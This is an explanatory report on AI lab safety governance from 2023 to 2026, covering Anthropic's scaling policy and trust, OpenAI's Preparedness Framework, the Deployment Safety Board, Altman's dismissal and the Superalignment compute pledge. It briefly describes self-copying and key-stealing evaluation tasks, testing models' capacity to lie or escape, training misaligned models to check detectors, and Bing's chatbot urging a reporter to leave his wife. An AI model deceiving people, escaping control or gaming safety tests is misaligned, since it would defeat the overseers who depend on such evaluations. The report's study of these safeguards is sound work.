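Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it and governments could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing one, Anthropic would need leading experts to try to get meaningful help from the model with a catastrophic attack, and fail.

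For self-copying, Anthropic gave five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake version of Anthropic's paid service that stole customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The rule was cautious because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass a task about half the time.

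Anthropic would run its tests every three months and whenever a model's *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed the threshold could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This margin depended on Anthropic judging the sixfold distance correctly, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

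If a model crossed the threshold before the security was ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Without that commitment, the promise to pause would have been hard to believe, because the company needed billions of dollars from investors. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report each quarter on whether the company was following the policy. Anthropic did not specify who would decide whether a test result was a false alarm, the question most likely to cause an argument between safety staff and executives.

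### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, a new Preparedness team would score models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, led the team, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*.

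The team would score each model with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards, which also covered versions that OpenAI had specially trained for misuse, determined how much security the model needed. The score with safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with the model. A bad score in any one category would trigger the restrictions.

| Score | What it means for weapons | What OpenAI could do if the score with safeguards was this high |
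|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | Release the model |
| Medium | Gives experts meaningful help with a known threat | Release the model |
| High | Gives the same help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Gives the same help to anyone, or lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat | Only work that makes it safer |

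Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, approved of having separate thresholds for release and further training.

The Preparedness team would send a monthly report to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appointed. The group's chair would send a recommendation to the chief executive, who made the decision. The board would see the same documents and could reverse his decision. The safety staff had no veto, since OpenAI added that its leaders could also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

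On paper, the board had the power to reverse decisions. But OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman only a month earlier, and he had returned within days. That episode might have made directors hesitate to use this power, but it doesn't show that the power was worthless, because delaying a product is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI also had the existing Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft had bypassed in India.

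### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company finds, partway through training, that its new model could help a student who has taken an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon.

At Anthropic, this would be a sign of ASL-3. If the company already had ASL-3 security and had defined ASL-4, it could continue training. Otherwise it would have to stop and investigate. If staff concluded that the test was too cautious, they could write a new one and resume training once the board approved the change. If the model had already exceeded the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it, and a group including the chief executive and the head of security would consider deleting it.

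OpenAI would probably find the problem sooner, because it planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. Because the model would score High without safeguards, OpenAI would have to tighten security, but its rules did not require it to stop training. It could then teach the model to refuse such requests, or offer it only to trusted users, and score it again. If the score fell to Medium, the chief executive could approve the release.

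Anthropic set a model's level by what the model could do with its refusals removed, because it reasoned that a thief could remove them with further training for less than 1% of the original training cost. Refusals counted only later, when experts tried to get past them before release.

Anthropic's rules were therefore stricter about having a dangerous model at all, but not in every respect. OpenAI would rate a model persuasive enough to swing a national election as High and could not release it without effective safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no test for persuasion. For autonomy, OpenAI would rate a model that could rent servers and complete odd jobs online as only Medium and could release it, but Anthropic might have found the same model close to ASL-3.

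### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board had to consult an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before changing the scaling policy. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust had five members with no financial interest in the company and held a special class of shares that let it choose some of the directors. Anthropic created these shares in May 2023, when it closed its third funding round, though its first investors had agreed to an early version in 2021.

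The first trustees were:

- **Neil Buddy Shah** (chair), head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- **Jason Matheny**, head of the research organisation RAND
- **Kanika Bahl**, head of the charity Evidence Action
- **Zach Robinson**, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US
- **Paul Christiano**, founder of ARC

Anthropic's board chose them, and they would choose their own successors. Christiano had also helped develop the idea behind the scaling policy and co-written the paper on extreme risks, so at least one of the people checking Anthropic was already familiar with its way of thinking.

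In 2023 the Trust had fairly little power. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic expected it to reach that majority within four years. The trustees received safety test results, were entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, and could request information, although Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. They could not order a pause, overrule the board or block a change to the scaling policy.

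Stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, and the required majority would increase over time. Morley and colleagues, who had helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, called this provision a "failsafe". Anthropic defended it by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that few people get such a design right the first time. That is reasonable, but it means the Trust was weakest against the stockholders it was supposed to balance, at least if they were united. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from June 2024, reports the voting thresholds for changing the Trust but says its author's earlier concerns that the Trust might be powerless "all still stand in some form".

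### Objections and replies

One objection to both sets of rules is that each company wrote its own tests, ran them and judged the results. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and promised independent audits, but its own leaders, board and advisory group would decide when to have them. In one example scenario, an audit takes place only if OpenAI can find qualified auditors. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in May that there were too few such auditors, and recommended that governments make outside audits compulsory for highly capable models. They also warned that a company might train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, much as Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests.

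No outsider could force either company to obey its rules. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic stressed that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and wanted every frontier developer to have one. If only one company pauses, its competitors can carry on and may overtake it. Still, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would not be acceptable for its own language models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were.

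The companies could also amend the rules. Anthropic said it could not sensibly write safeguards for systems nobody had seen, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to publish each change before it took effect. It also reserved the right, after consulting governments, to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had to be able to amend the rules because it hadn't yet defined ASL-4, but a company could use the same process to remove a threshold just as its model was about to cross it.

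### The rules by late 2026

Anthropic kept its main promise in the first revisions of its policy. Both the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and the version of May 2025 commit the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It was a "comprehensive rewrite", according to a copy of Anthropic's update page on Longterm Wiki. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had sections on risk reports, outside reviewers and recommendations for the whole industry. Outside review partly answers the complaint that Anthropic judged its own work, but reviewers can only report a danger, whereas the 2023 policy required the company to stop.

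The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still lets the company's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. It also removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, so the imagined election-swinging model would no longer be rated High. The larger change was in oversight. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a safety and security committee of the board to oversee major releases, according to an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The committee, led by Zico Kolter, can halt a release. Safety staff can therefore now take a case to someone other than the chief executive, though they still can't stop a model themselves.

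The Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained the most formal power. By October 2026 it could choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. As loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, this left three directors on each side, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust agreement was still secret, so outsiders could not check how stockholders might dissolve the Trust.

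Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) lists Shah as the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. When Anthropic filed to go public later in October, it gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on certain matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This protects the company from impatient investors, but it makes the Trust's choice of directors the main formal check on the founders.

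## Commercial pressure on OpenAI's safety work after ChatGPT

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework at the end of 2023, a year in which ChatGPT had made it one of the world's fastest-growing companies. It already had a review board for its most capable models, and people had bypassed that board at least once. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an interview because witnesses who lie can face prosecution. But these witnesses answered only the questions lawyers chose to ask, about events roughly three years earlier, and some by then ran competing companies or worked for Musk.

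### Users, money and computing power

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. By November 2023, Altman was reporting 100 million weekly users.

Microsoft followed its initial $1 billion investment with a little-publicised $2 billion in 2021, according to Fortune (2023). Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft then invested $10 billion in 2023, so more than three-quarters of its money came after ChatGPT's launch. A separate Fortune article (2023) compared the deal to OpenAI lending itself to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid the investment and more. Microsoft would therefore recover its money only if OpenAI earned a great deal.

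Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI had taken computing power from its research teams to keep ChatGPT running. The servers still crashed repeatedly, and the traffic monitoring tool kept failing, so employees had trouble seeing what users were doing. The safety teams were teaching ChatGPT to refuse abusive requests, but struggled to build even an automatic ban for repeat offenders. They wanted to slow down, but the product side wanted to build on ChatGPT's popularity, and OpenAI hired hundreds of people to expand its commercial products. In mid-November it temporarily stopped accepting new paying subscribers because it could not keep up with demand. That demand gave OpenAI an obvious reason to use its computers for products, even though it had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June.

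Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Both had left dissatisfied, and neither statement is easy to check against particular decisions.

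Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, argued in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that AI companies find it hard to prove to one another how careful they are. Each assumes that the others will cut corners to gain an advantage, which gives it a reason to do the same. He was describing the whole industry, and he added that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety. But he thought it would be irresponsible to rely on them, particularly for risks that are new, ambiguous, or unlikely but severe. This seems right for OpenAI in 2023. The company had a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that insulted people, since it would lose customers otherwise, but few customers would find out if it skipped a review.

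### The directors and ChatGPT

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that a jury saw two years later. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

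Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, but she had told the same story long before anyone called her as a witness and did not gain financially from it.

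Altman responded to the podcast within days, saying he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection. He said OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and that it used a type of model that had been available for about eight months. He also said he had talked a lot with the board about plans for releasing more capable models. The directors could still have been unaware of the date or form of the launch, which is what Toner and Zilis complained about.

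There may have been no rule for OpenAI to break when it released ChatGPT. The company later wrote that GPT-4 was the first model eligible for its Deployment Safety Board, so ChatGPT must have fallen below the board's threshold, which depended on what a model could do. ChatGPT mattered because of how many people used it and how competitors responded, and a review of its abilities would probably have missed both.

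### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Both companies described it in October 2023 in statements for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established its processes in 2021, well before any law required them to.

The DSB had to review any model above capability thresholds agreed by the companies before its first release or before either company put it into another product. Employees documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. These records could include results from red teaming and outside testers. Microsoft also ran its own later review of each finished product, since a product such as a search engine can have safeguards that the underlying model lacks.

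According to OpenAI (2023), the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On paper, both Microsoft and OpenAI needed its approval to deploy such models, but it had no say over whether to train them. In describing the DSB, neither company named its members, explained how they settled disagreements or mentioned a penalty for bypassing them. Safety staff could supply the evidence for a review, but neither company described them as having a veto.

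The reviews seem to have been fairly rough at first. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Microsoft's test in India

GPT-4 was the first model that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had to approve. In late 2022, Microsoft gave an early version to some Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

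The story became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told it to *The New York Times*. He said the DSB had learned of the India test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and had then done nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied having tested GPT-4 in India, then confirmed that it had done so without the DSB's approval. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* also points to a confirmation. Microsoft's statement for the UK summit, eight months before Kokotajlo spoke, had said that Bing's chatbot went through "extensive red teaming" and a limited preview, but its account of the launch did not mention India.

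Campbell told the jury that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the precedent worried her. She said OpenAI needed "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably" as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The review existed partly to find out how dangerous the model was, so people could not count on the danger being obvious when they decided whether to skip it. GPT-4 turned out not to be capable of copying itself or designing new weapons, but OpenAI knew this with reasonable confidence only after months of testing. The early release was therefore a small gamble that turned out well. It also showed that the DSB gave little protection against the partner that was paying for the computers.

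OpenAI's directors had a separate complaint, that Altman hadn't told them about the test. Keach Hagey reports this in her book about OpenAI, along with another incident from the same winter. According to a summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, so her version is weaker evidence than a document from the DSB would be. If it is accurate, this incident reflects worse on Altman than the India test does, because Microsoft made the decision in India, whereas here he gave the directors false information about a safety review, whether or not he knew it was false.

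### GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a similar incident in a video deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) and *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) both report this testimony.

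The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could process much longer texts. *The New Yorker* identified it, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, and Hagey had also done so in 2025. Hagey wrote that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman any such thing.

The DSB probably did review GPT-4 Turbo. According to TokenFeed, a news digest, Murati testified that she had the DSB review the model anyway, and she was in a position to know. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review. But this was a premise of his questions to a paid expert on nonprofits, who had to assume it was true in order to answer, and is not evidence. TokenFeed is a secondhand source, however, and the DSB has not published its records.

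Altman rejected the way trial testimony had portrayed him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He may have misunderstood something Kwon said. Murati's testimony establishes that she thought Altman's statement was untrue, but it does not establish that he meant to deceive her and gives no motive. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo for its first developer conference on 6 November 2023, so he may have wanted to avoid a delay.

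If Murati did send the model to the DSB, the safeguard worked because a senior executive distrusted what the chief executive had told her and checked it. A more junior employee might not have felt able to do so. The expert, David Schizer, thought a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct by its chief executive, even if the model proved safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

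### Altman's dismissal

Eleven days after the developer conference, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. By then the directors had been arguing with him for weeks over a paper.

Toner and two colleagues at CSET had published *Decoding Intentions* in October. It examined how governments and companies can make their promises believable by giving something up, and used Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as an example. The paper contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had appeared to set off. Altman complained, reasonably for a chief executive, that such criticism from a director was damaging, especially while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner says that he then began lying to other directors to get her removed. By her account, the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him, so the paper can't have been the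 original cause.

The board said publicly that it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In her deposition, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of problems with his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss him, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

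Many people outside the company assumed that the real reason for Altman's dismissal was safety. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought Hao and Warzel's reporting strongly supported this theory, with one side wanting to sell products quickly and the other wanting to proceed cautiously. Fortune (2025) also describes it as a response to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, particularly about AI safety.

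The people closest to the decision to dismiss Altman mostly say otherwise. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said he had checked before taking the job and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired, concluded that the dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

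These accounts are largely compatible. The directors don't appear to have thought that GPT-4 or its successor was too dangerous to release. But they could supervise the company's safety work only if Altman told them the truth about it, and several of the reported falsehoods and omissions concerned safety reviews. Sutskever's memos to the board included an accusation that Altman had deceived people about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew. Safety was therefore one of the main subjects on which the directors thought Altman had been dishonest, and a reason the dishonesty mattered so much, but it was not the dispute that led to his dismissal.

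### What the crisis meant for safety staff

OpenAI's safety staff did not unite in support of the directors. Leike publicly called for the board to resign. Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with him, first sided with the directors but then signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati had supplied some of the complaints about Altman, but she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to stay as chief executive. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

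After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many were also hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their loyalty to Altman may have been sincere, but his departure could also have cost them a lot of money. Although the directors had the legal power to dismiss him, he was back within five days.

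Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo remained. Campbell testified that the replacements concerned her because they did not have "the same kind of safety experience". Safety staff, who had never had much formal power over releases, had lost the directors most likely to listen to them.

Some employees who later left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Their exit agreements barred them from disparaging the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Hilton disclosed in May 2024 that he had signed one. Kokotajlo had refused and expected to lose his shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he had not known about it.

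The following month, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. Because these accusations came after 2023, the lack of public complaints that year is weak evidence that employees had no concerns.

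### OpenAI's defence

Altman told the jury that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Campbell had agreed under cross-examination that commercial products needed a lot of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Their disagreement goes back to OpenAI's Charter and depends on whether safety requires being at the cutting edge. If it does, the revenue that pays for larger models also pays for safety, but otherwise the commercial work is mostly a distraction.

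Schizer, the nonprofit expert, testified that in the 2023 deal with Microsoft the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. One of Microsoft's lawyers answered that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer said only that it could have had more. The question was a good one, but Campbell and Leike had complained about how OpenAI used its money rather than how much it had.

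OpenAI also argued for releasing products before anyone could be sure they were safe, because people use a chatbot in ways its makers don't foresee and some faults appear only in public use. "There are also limits to what anyone can learn in a lab," the company wrote in October 2023. After a release, its staff looked for new kinds of abuse, then changed the rules, the safeguards or the model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar argument after Bing's chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife, calling such faults "impossible to discover in the lab" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

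Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations only after users had run into faults in the chatbot. OpenAI and Microsoft later found that hackers working for foreign governments were using OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it published the findings so that others could protect themselves.

The argument is strongest for faults that are embarrassing or do limited harm, which a company can correct afterwards, and weak for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, since the first failure might be catastrophic. It also supports a small, monitored release more than a sudden one to 100 million people, and it does not justify skipping the DSB, whose job was to decide when a model was ready for the public to try. The India test was small and probably taught Microsoft something, but Microsoft could have asked the DSB first.

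OpenAI also argued in its defence that Musk was in no position to complain. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports its lawyers' argument that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI while he thought he could control it. Musk agreed under questioning that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and that his own company, xAI, had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

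Other witnesses for OpenAI, including Joshua Achiam, denied that the company had abandoned its safety commitments to pursue profit, according to *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026). Their testimony counts against the claim that nobody at OpenAI took safety seriously any more, but it does little to answer Murati or Campbell, who had described specific occasions when someone avoided a review or tried to.

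### The verdict

In May 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours before deciding that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The jury decided the case on the legal time limit, so it did not decide whether Altman had lied about the DSB. Even if it had ruled on Musk's main claims, it would not have needed to judge whether OpenAI's models were safe to release, because those claims concerned whether the company had betrayed its purpose as a charity.

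## OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would work on aligning AI much smarter than people, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had obtained by then. Most of OpenAI's safety promises were too vague to check, but this one included a number. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, amid complaints that it had never received close to that much. It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording could mean very different amounts and only internal records would show how the company divided its chips.

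### A four-year plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It admitted it had no way to control such a system, and said RLHF would not be enough because people could not reliably judge the work of something much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the Superalignment team together. Leike said most of the existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

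The method was a more ambitious version of OpenAI's August 2022 plan to automate alignment research, now using a great deal of computing power to run a roughly human-level AI researcher. To check that this system was aligned, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

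Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If human time is the bottleneck and AI does a share *a* of the work, the same people can produce this many times as much:

output = 1 / (1 − a)

Automating 90% of the tasks would allow 10 times as much research, 99% would allow 100 times as much, and 99.9% would allow 1,000 times as much. This is why Leike cared about automating the last few tasks.

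Filan returned to a worry OpenAI had acknowledged in 2022, that an AI able to do all this might already be dangerous. If so, the team would have to solve most of the problem before it got any help. Leike thought this depended on the order in which models gain skills. Researchers could measure how good a model was at lying or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it was for research. He also thought the system could do without long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. Filan doubted that anyone could choose the next experiment well without the larger aim in mind. Leike answered that the aim could go in the instructions, while training rewarded only whether a suggestion looked good to a person. This avoids training a system on four-year outcomes, but people would again have to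 judge research they may not fully understand.

### What the 20% could mean

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate the same 20% "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it expected many teams to contribute to that work.

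Leike partly clarified the promise that summer in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI already had or had ordered. Later orders did not count, so the promised amount would stay the same as OpenAI grew.

Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, where a unit is a fixed number of chips running for a year. The 20% pledge would then be 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If OpenAI later had 300 units a year, those 5 would be less than 2% of its computing power for the year.

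Even this assumes an even spread. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for *Fortune*, that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the amount. The source gave three possible readings, which come out as follows in the example:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
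| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the first reading, OpenAI promised 20 times as much computing power for the first year as under the third. Many people probably understood the promise in roughly the first way. Introducing the interview, Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI was giving the project 20% of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips it had not yet bought.

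It was also unclear who would get the computing power. Leike told Wiblin that it was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". The Superalignment team might develop a method, and another team that was better at running things on a large scale might use most of the chips. A small budget for the Superalignment team is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI broke its promise.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities even faster. Leike thought it was better to compare the pledge with the company's previous spending on alignment, and said it was much more than a threefold increase. He pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the pledge. His comparison is a fair way to judge whether alignment researchers would be better off than before. But the listener was asking about OpenAI's priorities, and an increase in alignment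 spending is weak evidence of those if the rest of the company is growing faster.

There was a reasonable case for saving most of the computing power until later. Leike said that none of the team's methods was yet ready to run at large scale. The team would need the most computing power at the end, when it had an automated researcher to run. Leike was also confident that OpenAI would provide more than 20% if the team had a good plan for using it.

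### The refused requests

Kahn's article appeared on 21 May 2024, days after the team's leaders had left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed team budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team got far less than the pledge had led its members to expect. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra chips, which OpenAI called "flex" compute, but the sources said that executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

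The team published its paper on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. A sixth source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

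These accounts may not be far apart, since a shortage that got worse in November must have begun earlier. But the timing affects how one judges the promise. If the shortage was mild until November, OpenAI may have meant the pledge seriously and then lost the executive who would have seen it through. If it was severe from July, the company seems to have announced the figure without arranging to supply the computing power. ChatGPT's popularity had left OpenAI short of chips, which could also explain a severe shortage in November.

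The half a dozen anonymous people are good evidence for things that they saw or that happened to their team, such as requests being turned down and nobody explaining how to count the 20%. Those who spoke to Kahn did so despite fearing they would lose their jobs or shares. Their disagreement about the timing is also mildly reassuring, because people who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have got that part straight. But their accounts were not independent. People around a team of this size talk to one another, and several may have been repeating the same colleague's estimate. Some may also have been angry about the departures that week.

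They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written. By May 2024 the pledge was ten months old, and in the example the Superalignment team should have had about 17 units by then on the first reading, 4 on the second and less than 1 on the third. A team receiving its 5% a year on schedule could truthfully have said it had nothing close to 20%.

According to the sources, OpenAI refused the team's requests for computing power even when they were far below the promised level. Leike had expected a good plan to be enough to get more chips. The refusals are more damaging than the percentage because a company planning to provide most of the computing power later would still have had plenty of reason to approve modest requests early on, so that the team could test its methods before running them at scale.

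Determining whether OpenAI kept its promise would require its allocation records. These would need to show how much computing power the company had or had ordered on 5 July 2023, what the Superalignment team received each quarter and what it had asked for. They would also need to cover other teams' use of computing power on the same problem, since that work could count towards the pledge. It would also help to know how often executives refused extra chips to teams working on products or capabilities. If every team was being refused, the Superalignment team was suffering from a general shortage, though the public promise should still have given it some priority.

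### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

People had begun leaving before the leaders did. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment, resigned on 15 February 2024 and declined to say why. In mid-May Sutskever announced that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

Leike resigned within days and was much less polite. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" until they finally reached "a breaking point". He wrote that his team had spent the past few months "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is the best single piece of evidence for the shortage, because Leike put his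 name to it, had led the team throughout, and had been publicly enthusiastic about the pledge ten months earlier. But he gave no figure and did not say that OpenAI had broken a promise. "Sometimes" is also milder than anything in Kahn's account, although Leike may have been choosing his words carefully.

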